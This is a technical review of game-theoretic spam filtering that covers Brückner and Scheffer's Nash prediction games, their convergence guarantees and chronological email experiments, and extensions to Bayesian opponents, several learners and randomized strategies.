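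$$w=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,\varphi(x_i),\qquad \varphi(\dot{x}_j)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Xi_{ij}\,\varphi(x_i).$$

The learner chooses the $n$ numbers $\alpha_i$, and the data generator chooses the $n\times n$ matrix $\Xi$. If $\Xi$ is the identity matrix, the mail is unchanged and the learner's problem is ordinary kernel training.

Requiring every move to be a combination of training messages restricts both players. With plain word features, for example, no combination contains a word that is missing from all the training messages. The restriction doesn't exclude the equilibrium if the full game has a unique equilibrium, squared penalties, and limits only on the length of each vector. Reversing the part of every move that lies outside these combinations would then leave all costs unchanged, so if that part weren't zero at the equilibrium, reversing it would give a second equilibrium.

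The second way is to compute explicit coordinates with kernel principal component analysis (kernel PCA). This gives each message $n$ coordinates whose inner products match the kernel on the training messages, so the algorithms can run as in the linear case. Brückner and colleagues use it in their experiments even though their kernel is linear, and it makes the game much smaller. Their mail from an email provider has 541,713 word features, so with 400 training emails the data generator would have to choose about 217 million numbers. In the new coordinates it chooses only 160,000.

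The learner needs only its weights to play the equilibrium, but the sender has to turn a transformed feature vector back into an email, which is known as the pre-image problem. Several emails may have the same feature vector, and the sender can pick any of them because both players' cost functions have the same values for all of them. Finding one may require non-convex optimization, though Brückner and colleagues also mention a non-iterative method. The problem is harder when no email matches the vector, for example when the vector contains 0.83 of the word "refinance". The sender then has to use a nearby message, and the equilibrium costs are no longer exact.

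### Running times

Brückner and colleagues timed both algorithms on 50 to 3,200 training emails from an email provider, and neither was clearly faster. The line search usually converged in a few iterations, but each iteration involves solving several optimization problems. In total, it took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training of the corresponding classifier. The extragradient method's iterations need much less computation, but it often took several thousand of them to converge.

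The stopping rule probably accounts for some of this time. A squared movement below $10^{-14}$ means the moves changed by less than a ten-millionth, far more precision than a spam filter is likely to need. A small movement also doesn't prove the players are near an equilibrium, since the algorithm may be taking short steps. $V$ would be a better test, because it bounds how much either player could still gain by changing its move, and the line search already computes it.

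### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

The 2012 article cites theorems that both algorithms converge but doesn't say how fast. Recent work gives rates for other versions of the extragradient method, and the strongest of them need the pseudo-gradient to be strongly monotone:

$$\bigl(g(a)-g(b)\bigr)^\top(a-b)\ge\mu\lVert a-b\rVert^2 \quad\text{for some }\mu>0\text{ and all } a,b.$$

This is a stronger form of Rosen's condition. A prediction game that meets the 2012 conditions satisfies it, because a continuous pseudo-Jacobian that is positive definite everywhere on a compact set is uniformly positive definite there.

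*Extragradient and Past Extragradient Methods for $(L_0,L_1)$-Lipschitz Variational Inequalities* (Greenberg and Loizou, 2026) proves that the extragradient method converges linearly for such games, meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per iteration. The step sizes don't depend on $\mu$, and a line-search version doesn't require knowing in advance how quickly the gradient can change. The paper proves the same for the past extragradient method, which reuses the gradient from the previous trial point, so it computes only one new gradient per iteration.

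Linear convergence can still be slow. Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the gradient to the change in the moves that causes it. *A Hybrid Algorithm for Monotone Variational Inequalities* (2026) gives the classical limits on the step size as $2\mu/L^2$ for plain projected steps and $1/L$ for the extragradient method. For NLR with 400 emails, equal cost factors, $\rho_L=1$ and $\rho_G=4$, the uniqueness proof guarantees only $\mu\approx0.0075$, and $L$ could be about 26 if messages contain up to 100 different words. Plain steps would then have to be shorter than about 0.00002, compared with 0.04 for the extragradient method. The number of extragradient iterations grows roughly in proportion to $L/\mu$, which is about 3,500 here. This could help explain the thousands of iterations in 2012.

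Most of the difficulty comes from the factor $1/n$ in the data generator's cost, which makes each message move very slowly. Taking steps $n$ times longer for the messages than for the weights is equivalent to rescaling the messages. In this example, this change raises the guaranteed $\mu$ to about 0.70 and lowers the ratio to around 40. The 2012 algorithm uses the same step length for the messages and the weights.

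A second problem is that $L$ depends on the limits on the players' moves. In NLR the gradient can change faster when messages are larger, so generous limits force a tiny step size if it must be safe for every allowed move. *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Shen and Kılınç-Karzan, 2026) avoids this by estimating $L$ near the current point. Its method requires only monotonicity, so $\mu$ may be zero, and a measure of the remaining error provably falls faster than $1/\sqrt{T}$ in the number of iterations $T$. The result also covers an NSVM with $\rho_L\rho_G$ at its bound, which the uniqueness theorem excludes.

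Their guarantee covers the last point the algorithm reaches, whereas many older results cover only the average of all the points. As *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method* (2026) notes, the average can converge while the points cycle forever. Averaging can also destroy the sparsity that the NSVM was designed to achieve.

Faster methods exist for narrower classes of games. *Solving Monotone Linear-Quadratic Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems via Quadratic Programming* (2026) gives a method with error of order $1/k^2$ after $k$ iterations, again for the last point. The method applies to prediction games with linear losses and squared penalties, but not to NLR or the NSVM, whose objectives aren't quadratic.

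These guarantees don't cover games whose regularization is too weak to make the pseudo-gradient monotone. Marrinan and colleagues' method, which doesn't need monotonicity, follows the gradient of a regularized version of $V$. In general, it guarantees only a stationary point, where following that gradient brings no further improvement. If the provider evaluates $V$ there and gets zero, the point is an equilibrium, though there may be others.

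## Tests on chronologically ordered email

An accurately computed equilibrium can still produce a poor spam filter if real spammers don't behave like the model's data generator. Brückner and Scheffer (2009) and Brückner and colleagues (2012) therefore sorted real email by date, trained filters on the oldest messages and tested them on later ones.

### The 2009 tests

Brückner and Scheffer used 65,000 public emails from 2000 to 2002 and 40,000 private emails from 2000 to 2007. They avoided a standard benchmark because its spam had fabricated delivery dates. They drew 200 emails at random from the 6,000 oldest in each collection, trained every method on them, and repeated this 50 times.

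The tests scored the filters by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen spam message gets a higher decision value than a randomly chosen legitimate one. Unlike the F-measure, AUC doesn't depend on the filter's threshold for blocking a message.

Two of the five methods were ordinary logistic regression and a support vector machine (SVM). A third, the Invar-SVM, was trained against a worst-case opponent who could alter a limited number of words in each spam message. The last two were equilibrium filters. "Nash" was the equilibrium when both players had logistic losses, and "Minimax" was the equilibrium for antagonistic losses, computed using the joint cost.

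All three methods that model an opponent did significantly better than the two that don't. The two equilibrium filters, Nash and Minimax, also beat the Invar-SVM. Minimax was slightly better than Nash on the public mail, and they didn't differ significantly on the private mail. All the margins were small, since the AUC plots start at 0.98 and 0.985. These results favour modelling an opponent, but they give no reason to model a self-interested opponent rather than one with antagonistic losses.

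The Nash filter did better in the test that weighted only the provider's losses by file size, which made the players' objectives differ. A provider can save storage by blocking more mail, but then it loses more legitimate messages. The Nash filter did best at almost every setting of this trade-off, often by several standard errors. It also beat versions of logistic regression and the SVM that used the same file sizes, so its advantage over them came from modelling the spammer.

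The comparison with Minimax is less fair, because Minimax didn't use the file sizes. Brückner and Scheffer point out that Minimax can't represent different costs for the two players. But they could have given both players the storage costs, which would have shown how much of the gap came from the file sizes alone.

### Twenty periods of later mail

The 2012 tests used four larger collections:

| Collection | Emails | Period |
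|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 169,612 | June 2007 to April 2010 |
| Public mailing lists, with spam from a spam trap | 128,117 | April 1999 to May 2006 |
| The researchers' private mail and newsletters | 108,178 | August 2005 to March 2010 |
| TREC 2007, a public benchmark | 75,496 | April to July 2007 |

For each collection, Brückner and colleagues drew 20 samples of 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest mail and trained every method on each sample. They divided the later mail into 20 consecutive periods and compared the methods' F-measures in each period, using a paired t-test at the 5% level. Every pair of methods therefore met 80 times. The table gives significant wins and losses for the two Nash filters:

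| | Logistic regression | SVM | SVM with trigonometric loss | Invar-SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLR | 59:5 | 57:8 | 70:2 | 57:5 |
| NSVM | 71:2 | 65:2 | 74:2 | 57:3 |

The NSVM beat NLR 30 times and lost 22 times, so there was little between them.

NLR and logistic regression use the same loss for the learner, so NLR's 59:5 score against logistic regression isolates the effect of adding an opponent. The matching baseline for the NSVM is the SVM with trigonometric loss, which minimizes the same objective on unchanged mail. That baseline lost to the ordinary SVM 53 times and never won. The ordinary SVM is therefore the harder comparison for the NSVM, which beat it 65:2, although the two also differ in their loss.

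The 80 comparisons aren't independent, because the same 20 filters were tested on all 20 periods of a collection. The counts also don't measure the size of the differences. The Nash filters' lead was clearest on the provider's mail and smallest on TREC 2007, where most methods performed about equally. Brückner and colleagues believe that mail changed very little in the three months TREC 2007 covers, which would have left the Nash filters almost nothing to anticipate. That explanation fits the theory, but a single short collection can't confirm it.

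### What the F-measure rewards

The choice of score may have helped the Nash filters. They train on spam that looks less suspicious than the original, which pushes the decision boundary towards the legitimate mail. Rota Bulò and colleagues illustrate the same shift in a related game, and note that the filter may then block more legitimate messages.

Blocking legitimate messages lowers the F-measure only slightly when most mail is spam. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 messages are spam. One filter catches 630 of them and blocks 3 legitimate messages, for an F-measure of 0.945. Another catches 665 and blocks 15 legitimate messages, for an F-measure of 0.964. A provider that loses customers over missing business letters would probably prefer the first filter. Brückner and colleagues describe a provider's goal as a high detection rate with almost no false alarms.

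These collections are 65% to 77% spam, so a filter that blocked everything would have an F-measure between 0.79 and 0.87. The plot for the provider's mail runs from 0.76 to 0.94. The training samples were half spam, so an ordinary filter trained on them may have blocked too little of the later mail. Nash filters tend to block more, which would partly correct this even if spammers had changed nothing. Testing the ordinary filters at different thresholds would have shown how much of the gain came from this correction.

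The 2009 results are measured in AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold. The equilibrium filters still scored higher, so they ranked later mail better and didn't just block more of it. But those results came from different collections, and the margins were small.

### What protection costs when nobody attacks

Historical mail doesn't reveal whether its senders were playing an equilibrium. Brückner and colleagues therefore also ran what they call a semi-artificial test. The simulated sender either left its sample of old mail alone or changed it as the equilibrium prescribes. An ordinary filter and a Nash filter each faced both versions. The table gives average F-measures over 100 repetitions:

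| Collection | Filters | Ordinary, unchanged mail | Ordinary, equilibrium mail | Nash, unchanged mail | Nash, equilibrium mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Logistic regression, NLR | 0.957 | 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| Provider | SVM, NSVM | 0.955 | 0.928 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
| Mailing lists | Logistic regression, NLR | 0.987 | 0.958 | 0.984 | 0.976 |
| Mailing lists | SVM, NSVM | 0.987 | 0.961 | 0.985 | 0.976 |
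| Private | Logistic regression, NLR | 0.961 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.912 |
| Private | SVM, NSVM | 0.961 | 0.932 | 0.957 | 0.936 |
| TREC 2007 | Logistic regression, NLR | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.979 | 0.961 |
| TREC 2007 | SVM, NSVM | 0.979 | 0.960 | 0.981 | 0.968 |

On the provider's mail, the sender's changes lowered logistic regression's F-measure by 0.045 and barely changed NLR's. But NLR scores 0.033 less than logistic regression if nobody changes anything, and only 0.013 more if the sender plays the equilibrium. A provider that cared only about the average F-measure would therefore choose NLR only if it thought an attack was more than about 72% likely. For the NSVM, the threshold is 59%. On the mailing lists, a probability of 12% to 14% is enough.

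The test's design favours the Nash filters, because they face exactly the kind of opponent they were built for. But it also makes the test easier for the ordinary filters, because the simulated sender writes its mail in response to a Nash filter even when the provider is using logistic regression. A sender who knew which filter the provider was using could probably do more damage.

### Guessing how much spammers mind changing their mail

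The size of the simulated attack depends on $\rho_G$, which Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate from data. They trained NLR on samples from the 2,000 oldest emails, tuned the parameters on samples from the next 2,000, and tested it on the rest. They hoped that spammers had already begun to adapt between the first batch and the second.

The learner's own parameter $\rho_L$ could be estimated well this way for any fixed $\rho_G$. But $\rho_G$ had almost no effect on the F-measure for the held-out mail and a much stronger effect on the later test mail, so a bad choice of $\rho_G$ matters but is hard to detect on held-out mail. For all further tests, Brückner and colleagues set $\rho_G=8$ for NLR and $\rho_G=2$ for the NSVM on every collection, because these values generally did best on held-out mail across many values of $\rho_L$.

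Part of the problem may be that the held-out mail covers so little time. If the provider's mail arrived at a steady rate, 2,000 emails cover about 12 days, while the whole collection covers nearly three years. A provider with a long archive could train on one year's mail and tune on the next year's. That would show how much spam changes in a year, but it would not separate the spammers' changes from natural drift.

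The Nash learner is supposed to do better than the minimax learner because it uses the opponent's objective, and $\rho_G$ is a large part of that objective. Without a good estimate of $\rho_G$, much of this argument is harder to apply. The choice of $\rho_G$ also affects whether the equilibrium is guaranteed to be unique. With $\rho_G=8$ and equal numbers of spam and legitimate messages, NLR is certain to have a single equilibrium if $\rho_L$ is at least 0.078, but tuning $\rho_L$ for accuracy may give a smaller value.

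### How many words the model changes

The equilibrium also predicts how spammers will rewrite their mail. Brückner and colleagues counted the average changes per spam message:

| Collection | NLR, words added | NLR, words removed | NSVM, words added | NSVM, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 22.5 | 31.2 | 17.9 | 23.8 |
| Mailing lists | 8.6 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| Private | 24.3 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 7.3 |
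| TREC 2007 | 15.0 | 11.4 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

Legitimate messages hardly changed in any collection. The Invar-SVM's imaginary opponent, by contrast, adds no words to spam messages and removes an average of 23.9 to 24.8 from each, close to its limit of 25.

These figures don't match how much the mail changed. NLR predicts about 26 changes per spam message for TREC 2007, which covers three months of mail that the researchers think hardly changed. For the mailing lists, which cover seven years, it predicts fewer than 20. The model doesn't account for how much time will pass before the filter is used on new mail. Brückner attributes the differences between collections to the learner's regularization parameter, which he tuned separately for each one. This makes sense because stronger regularization makes the filter's weights smaller, so the model predicts fewer changes.

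### Small samples and working filters

Brückner and colleagues varied the training sample from 50 to 3,200 of the provider's emails. The Nash filters had their largest lead on small samples, and the lead shrank as the samples grew. The researchers conclude that the benefit is greatest for small to medium samples.

The tests stop at 3,200 emails, so they don't show whether the Nash filters would keep any advantage at the scale of a large provider. Brückner writes that working spam filters learn from millions of emails, and that not all of his methods can be applied directly to that much data. The Nash filters' long training times also make them hard to use at that scale.

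The hosting company STRATO funded Brückner's doctoral research through a joint project on spam filtering. In his acknowledgements, he thanks its developers for their patience while he implemented his algorithms and says the cooperation let him put his findings into practice. He doesn't say which algorithms he implemented, so it's unclear whether a Nash filter ever sorted customers' mail. According to the German Research Foundation's summary of a follow-up project, game-theoretic filters stay accurate for longer but "are not immediately practical for large data sets".

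That project, *Solving Prediction Games with Parallel Batch Gradient Descent* (Großhans and Scheffer, 2015), divides the work into batches that run in parallel and combines the results in a final step, so the processors need very little coordination. This addresses the time needed to train on more mail, but leaves open whether the Nash filter would still be more accurate after that training.

### Drift is not a response

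The spammers in these collections never faced the filters under test. Some were trying to evade filters, but only the ones in use at the time. The mail also changed for reasons unrelated to filters, such as new products and new topics of conversation. The tests therefore show that Nash filters handled the changes that happened better, but they don't show how spammers would have reacted to a Nash filter. If the filters of the time resembled baselines such as logistic regression or an SVM, some of the spam may have been written to evade that kind of filter.

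The filters also stayed fixed after training, for almost three years on the provider's mail and longer on the mailing lists. Email providers retrain their filters, so an ordinary filter retrained every month would have been a useful comparison. It would probably have reduced the Nash filters' lead in the later periods.

A separate experiment in the thesis tested a simpler correction for drift. Brückner gave the learner access to unlabelled test mail, so that it could put more weight on the old messages that most resembled the new ones. On most of the collections this did no better than ordinary training, which suggests that not every correction for drift would produce the Nash filters' gains. He suggests that reweighting failed because it leaves fewer messages with any real influence, and because some new mail may resemble nothing in the old sample.

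Rota Bulò and colleagues tested the NSVM against a simulated attacker who does respond to the filter. They trained on 1,000 emails from TREC 2007 and tested on about 2,000 slightly later ones. The attacker knew all the filter's weights and changed up to a fixed number of the most influential words in each spam message. They scored each filter by the share of spam it caught when it blocked 1% of legitimate mail, so a filter couldn't score higher by blocking more of everything.

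As the attacker changed more words, the NSVM was no more robust than an ordinary SVM. The Invar-SVM was more robust, although it had lost to the NSVM by 3:57 in the 2012 ranking. Rota Bulò and colleagues explain that the Invar-SVM's weights are more evenly spread, so an attacker has to change more words to lower the score. They found similar results for malware hidden in PDF files. On handwritten digits, where the attacker altered pixels, the NSVM beat the ordinary SVM.

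This attacker breaks the assumption that both players move at the same time, and the NSVM had gained least on TREC 2007 in 2012, so the result doesn't refute the earlier tests. But a provider can't count on the NSVM for protection once spammers have worked out how the filter weighs each word.

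## Opponents with unknown costs and games with several learners

To compute an equilibrium filter, a provider has to know what spammers want and how much they mind changing their mail. Brückner and colleagues couldn't estimate $\rho_G$ reliably from old email, and spammers have no reason to reveal it. A Bayesian game allows for this uncertainty by giving the learner a prior, which is a probability distribution over the opponent's possible costs. The learner then chooses the filter that minimizes its own expected cost.

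Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, applied this idea to regression, where the learner predicts a number instead of a class. In their game, the data generator knows both players' costs, but the learner is uncertain about the data generator's.

### A regression game with a hidden cost

For email, the number could be a spam score, with 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail. Let $y_i$ be the correct score for message $i$ and $z_i$ the score that the data generator wants. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, give the costs in the 2013 game as

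$$\theta_L=\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_{L,i}(w^\top\dot{x}_i-y_i)^2+\lVert w\rVert^2,\qquad \theta_G=\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_{G,i}(w^\top\dot{x}_i-z_i)^2+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\dot{x}_i-x_i\rVert^2.$$

The learner does not know the weights $c_{G,i}$, which measure how much the data generator cares about each score compared with the cost of changing the message. It knows only the prior $q$ over these weights.

The data generator's strategy is a rule $\sigma$ that gives the transformed data for each possible value of $c_G$. A Bayesian equilibrium is a pair $(w^*,\sigma^*)$ that meets two conditions:

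- $w^*$ minimizes the learner's expected cost $\mathbb{E}_q[\theta_L(w,\sigma^*(c_G))]$.
- For every value of $c_G$ (except possibly a set with probability zero), $\sigma^*(c_G)$ minimizes the data generator's cost against $w^*$.

If the prior puts all its probability on one value, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

With quadratic costs, the data generator's best reply has an explicit formula. After the change, the learner's prediction for message $i$ is

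$$w^\top\dot{x}_i=\frac{w^\top x_i+c_{G,i}\lVert w\rVert^2 z_i}{1+c_{G,i}\lVert w\rVert^2},$$

a weighted average of the original prediction and the data generator's target. The prediction moves closer to the target if the data generator cares more about the score or if the learner uses larger weights.

This newly calculated example has one spam message with $x=2$, $y=1$, $z=0$ and $c_L=1$. If the learner knows that $c_G=4$, the equilibrium is $w=0.5$ and $\dot{x}=1$. Suppose instead that the learner knows only that $c_G$ is equally likely to be 0 or 8, which has the same mean. A sender with $c_G=0$ doesn't care about the score and leaves the message at 2, while a sender with $c_G=8$ cuts the feature to 0.823. The learner's equilibrium weight is then 0.423, much closer to the 0.4 it would choose if no sender changed the message. A learner who planned for the average sender and played 0.5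 would have an expected cost about 5% higher against these two possible messages.

### When the Bayesian equilibrium is unique

Großhans and colleagues proved their uniqueness theorem for quadratic costs. Guo and colleagues show that this theorem is a special case of a condition like Rosen's, except that the inequality must hold on average over the prior. Their condition also covers other smooth convex costs, including logistic ones.

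The 2012 bound extends to this setting in a simple way. (This extension is a new calculation and doesn't come from the papers.) Suppose that the prior allows $K$ values of $c_G$, all positive, and treat the data generator with each value as a separate player. The Bayesian game is then an ordinary prediction game with $K$ copies of every message, and each copy counts for the learner in proportion to its probability. The 2012 proof carries over and gives a unique equilibrium if the losses have equal curvature and

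$$\rho_L\rho_G>\frac{\tau^2}{\lambda_L\lambda_G}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_{L,i}\,\mathbb{E}_q[c_{G,i}].$$

The condition stays the same except that the mean of the data generator's cost factor replaces its known value. Uncertainty that leaves the mean unchanged therefore doesn't make the condition stricter.

When $\rho_G$ is uncertain, the condition depends on the mean of $1/\rho_G$, not the mean of $\rho_G$, because only the ratio of $c_G$ to $\rho_G$ affects how the sender plays. For NLR with equal cost factors, the condition becomes $\rho_L\ge\mathbb{E}_q[1/\rho_G]$. If $\rho_G$ is equally likely to be 1 or 16, the learner needs $\rho_L\ge0.53$. Using the average value of 8.5 would wrongly give a threshold of 0.12.

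Squared losses have the same constant curvature for both players, so they automatically meet the 2012 theorem's hardest condition. But their slopes have no upper limit, unlike those of the logistic loss. Here $\tau$ is the largest value of $|2s-y-z|$ over the predictions $s$ that the available moves allow. With $y=1$ and $z=0$, $\tau$ is 1 if predictions stay between 0 and 1. If they can range from −10 to 10, $\tau$ is 21 and the required product is 441 times larger. If the moves are unlimited, as in Guo and colleagues' quadratic example, no amount of regularization satisfies either this bound or Guo and colleagues' monotonicity condition. The equilibrium can still be unique, as it is in both versions of the one-message example.

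### Computing the equilibrium

The 2013 algorithm looks for a fixed point, a weight vector that is the learner's best reply to the data the adversary produces in response to it. In the example with two possible senders, repeated best replies starting from $w=0.4$ give 0.4250, 0.4225 and 0.4228, so they settle quickly. Guo and colleagues point out that the algorithm is not guaranteed to converge in general.

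They propose two algorithms that do, one of which is for priors with finitely many values. At each step, it draws one value at random from the prior, then updates the learner and the data generator's move for that value only, so the work per step doesn't grow with the number of values. If the game is strongly monotone, the expected squared error falls in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the number of steps.

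Guo and colleagues didn't test either of these algorithms. For quadratic costs they used a third method, which substitutes the data generator's best reply into the learner's cost and minimizes the result over $w$. They present this as a way to compute the Bayesian equilibrium, but it solves a different problem, in which the learner is a Stackelberg leader, because the substitution makes the data change with every $w$ the learner considers.

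In the one-message example with $c_G=4$ known, the substituted problem gives $w\approx0.32$. This isn't an equilibrium weight, because the sender's best reply to it is $\dot{x}\approx1.42$, and the learner's best reply to that message is a weight of about 0.47. The leader's cost is 0.40, compared with 0.50 at the equilibrium. A small weight gives the sender less reason to change the message, but this only affects a sender who reacts to the actual filter.

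Their experiments used Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, from which they drew 500 for training and 500 for testing in each of ten random splits. They simulated an attacker whose costs came from a Gaussian, gamma or lognormal prior. Their method had lower prediction errors than ridge regression (least squares with a squared penalty on the weights), the 2013 algorithm, and a Nash strategy based on the prior's mean. Ridge regression and the Nash strategy did fairly well when the prior had a small variance and badly when it had a large one, as one would expect if the problem is planning for the average attacker. But some of the advantage over the 2013 algorithm may come from solving the leader's problem rather than from computing the equilibrium more accurately. The learner also knew the exact prior that generated the attacks, so they didn't test what happens when a provider's prior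 is wrong.

Loiseau and Roussillon (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, study classification against an attacker whose objective the defender doesn't know. They describe this uncertainty as overlooked, although Großhans and colleagues had modelled it for regression eight years earlier. Their defender can choose any classifier, not just a linear one. They prove that threshold rules with few parameters describe all the equilibria. This gives a training method that is provably close to optimal, with guarantees that don't depend on the number of possible messages.

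### The common-knowledge objection

With a prior, a player does not need to know the opponent's costs, but it still needs to know something about the opponent's beliefs. In the one-message example, the sender with $c_G=8$ cuts the feature to 0.823 because it expects a weight of 0.423, which it can work out only if it knows the learner's prior. If it wrongly thought the learner was certain that $c_G=4$, it would expect a weight of 0.5 and cut the feature to 0.667.

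Game theory usually assumes that the costs are common knowledge, meaning that both players know them, both know that they both know them, and so on. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) consider this doubtful in security, where opponents try to conceal information. Bayesian games allow players to be uncertain about each other's costs, but still assume that the prior over those costs is common knowledge.

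Rios Insua and colleagues propose adversarial risk analysis instead, in which the defender forecasts the attack and doesn't solve for an equilibrium. When both sides move simultaneously, it works as follows:

1. The defender puts probability distributions on the attacker's costs and on what the attacker expects the defender to do.
2. The defender draws one set of costs and expectations from these distributions and calculates the attacker's best move.
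3. Repeating this many times gives a probability distribution over attacks.
4. The defender chooses the filter with the lowest expected cost against that distribution.

The attacker's expectations are the hardest to estimate, because the defender has to consider how the attacker analyses the defender's problem, which depends on what the attacker thinks the defender expects. Rios Insua and colleagues suggest continuing this reasoning until the defender has no more information to use, and then assigning a distribution that favours no particular answer.

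In the example with two possible senders, suppose the provider stops immediately and assumes the sender considers every weight between 0 and 1 equally likely. A sender with $c_G=8$ would then cut the feature to 0.545, and the provider's best weight is 0.404. If the provider instead assumes the sender expects the naive weight of 0.4, the forecast is 0.877 and the best weight is 0.425. Both weights are close to the equilibrium weight of 0.423, so the choice of stopping point matters little here.

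The initial belief matters more in a game with several equilibria. In the earlier spam example, which has three, further rounds of reasoning lead to the heavy-weight or the light-weight equilibrium depending on that belief. A forecasting provider doesn't need a uniqueness theorem, because it solves an ordinary optimization problem, but its choice of filter depends on a belief that it may have little evidence for.

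The result also need not be a Nash equilibrium, as Rios Insua and colleagues acknowledge, so a spammer who learned which filter the provider had chosen might well want to change the mail. Unlike a minimax filter, the method doesn't limit the damage if the forecast is wrong. It makes most sense for a provider with good records of past attacks, who can base the forecast on those records and not only on guesses about the spammer's reasoning.

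### Several learners facing one attacker

Brückner merged all filter providers into a single learner. *Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners* (Tong, Yu and colleagues, 2018) keeps them separate, because spammers and malware writers usually use one attack against many organizations. In this game, $m$ learners simultaneously choose linear regression models. The attacker then sees all the models and chooses one set of changes to the data. The game is therefore a Nash game among the learners and a Stackelberg game between them and the attacker.

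Each message is malicious with probability $\beta$. The attacker wants every learner's predictions to be close to a target $z$ and pays $\rho_G$ times the squared size of the changes. Its best reply has an explicit formula, and substituting this into the learners' costs leaves a game among the learners alone. The resulting costs are hard to work with because they contain the inverse of a matrix that depends on every model. Tong and colleagues replace learner $j$'s cost with

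$$\lVert Xw_j-y\rVert^2+\frac{\beta}{\rho_G^2}\lVert z-y\rVert^2\sum_{k=1}^{m}(w_k^\top w_j)^2,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the unchanged messages. This approximate game has exactly one equilibrium, and all the learners choose the same weights in it. The proof uses Rosen's condition with equal weights for all the players. Unlike the 2012 theorem, it needs no minimum amount of regularization, only that no feature is a linear combination of the others. Each learner can find the equilibrium alone by minimizing

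$$\lVert Xw-y\rVert^2+\frac{\beta(m+1)}{2\rho_G^2}\lVert z-y\rVert^2\lVert w\rVert^4.$$

The number of learners affects only the strength of the penalty on large weights, which is three times as strong with five learners as with one. Even so, the equilibrium penalty is too weak for the learners as a group. If five learners agreed to use whichever common model minimized their shared cost, the factor $(m+1)/2=3$ would become $m=5$. In the approximate game, large weights in one model raise the other learners' costs too, and each learner ignores this when choosing alone. (This comparison is a new calculation.)

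The uniqueness result applies to the approximate game, but not necessarily to the original one. Tong and colleagues justify the approximation by showing that it is an upper bound on the true cost after adding a constant, which they then drop. This is weak support, because adding a large enough constant makes any continuous function an upper bound on any other over a bounded set of models, and the bound can fail without the constant.

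A small case shows how far apart the two games can be. Take one learner and one message that is certain to be malicious, with $x=2$, $y=1$, $z=0$ and $\rho_G=1$:

| Method | Weight | Learner's loss after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, ignoring the attacker | 0.500 | 0.040 |
| Approximate game | 0.453 | 0.061 |
| Original game | 1.000 | 0 |

The approximation lowers the weight when the learner should raise it. One message is an extreme case, since a single weight can fit it perfectly, but the approximation needs support from experiments.

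Tong and colleagues tested it with five learners on wine ratings, Boston house prices and maliciousness scores for PDF files. When the learners knew the attacker's parameters, the equilibrium models had lower errors under attack than least squares, ridge regression and lasso (which penalizes the absolute sizes of the weights). With no attack, lasso did better on the PDF files. The equilibrium models usually kept their advantage when the learners had wrong estimates of $\beta$, $\rho_G$ and $z$, and on the PDF files overestimating the attacker was safer than underestimating it.

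None of the three baselines models an attacker. The experiments therefore support preparing for an attack, but they don't show that a learner benefits from taking the other learners into account. A comparison with the same method for $m=1$ would have tested that directly.

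## Randomized strategies and games without convex costs

In the games so far, each player settles on a single move. If a spam filter never changes, spammers can keep reusing any wording that gets through. An email provider can make its filtering less predictable by choosing a filter at random for each message. Even a sender who knows every filter and its probability then can't tell which one will check the next message.

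Suppose that a provider can block mail containing "refinance" or mail containing "remortgage", but that blocking both would stop too much legitimate mail. A spammer has to use one of the two words. The provider loses 1 if the spam gets through. The spammer loses 1 if the filter blocks it, plus 0.2 for writing "remortgage", which sells less well. Each cell gives the provider's loss and then the spammer's:

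| | Spammer writes "refinance" | Spammer writes "remortgage" |
|---|---|---|
| Provider blocks "refinance" | 0, 1 | 1, 0.2 |
| Provider blocks "remortgage" | 1, 0 | 0, 1.2 |

No cell is an equilibrium, because the spammer wants to switch words whenever the filter blocks the message, and the provider wants to switch filters whenever the message gets through. In the only equilibrium, the provider blocks "refinance" with probability 0.6 and the spammer writes each word half the time. The spammer then expects to lose 0.6 with either word, and the provider expects to lose 0.5 with either filter.

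If the provider used a fixed filter that the spammer knew, it would lose 1 every time. If it chooses the filter at random and the spammer knows only the probabilities, its expected loss is at most 0.6. But the provider has to draw again before senders can work out which filter is running, and it still needs to know the spammer's costs to set the probabilities. For example, if "remortgage" sold just as well, the right probability would be 0.5.

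*When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) analyses a similar game, in which a defender mixes two classifiers that differ in accuracy and robustness and an adversary chooses how often to attack. It gives conditions for an equilibrium in which both players randomize, and proves that this equilibrium is unique.

### Randomizing gains nothing when costs are convex

Players in the word game need to randomize because they must make each move fully or not at all. In the 2012 game, moves vary continuously and each player's cost curves upward in its own move, so playing the average of two moves always has a lower expected cost than flipping a coin between them. In the one-message game, the learner's cost is 0.488 at its equilibrium weight of 0.502. If it flips a coin between 0.402 and 0.602, its expected cost against the same message rises to 0.496.

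The sender's cost also curves upward, even when the learner randomizes. Neither player therefore mixes at an equilibrium, and where the 2012 theorem guarantees a single equilibrium, allowing mixed strategies adds no others. (This argument applies a standard fact about convex functions and doesn't come from the 2012 article.)

### The randomized prediction game

Rota Bulò and colleagues nevertheless extended the 2012 game to players who randomize. Each player chooses the parameters of a probability distribution, such as the mean and variance of a Gaussian. The learner's parameters $\psi_L$ determine how it draws its weights $w$, and the data generator's parameters $\psi_G$ determine how it draws the transformed data $\dot{x}$. Each player minimizes its expected cost,

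$$\bar\theta_L(\psi_L,\psi_G)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\theta_L(w,\dot{x})\bigr],\qquad \bar\theta_G(\psi_L,\psi_G)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\theta_G(w,\dot{x})\bigr].$$

This is narrower than a general mixed strategy, because a learner restricted to Gaussians can't put half its probability on each of two very different filters.

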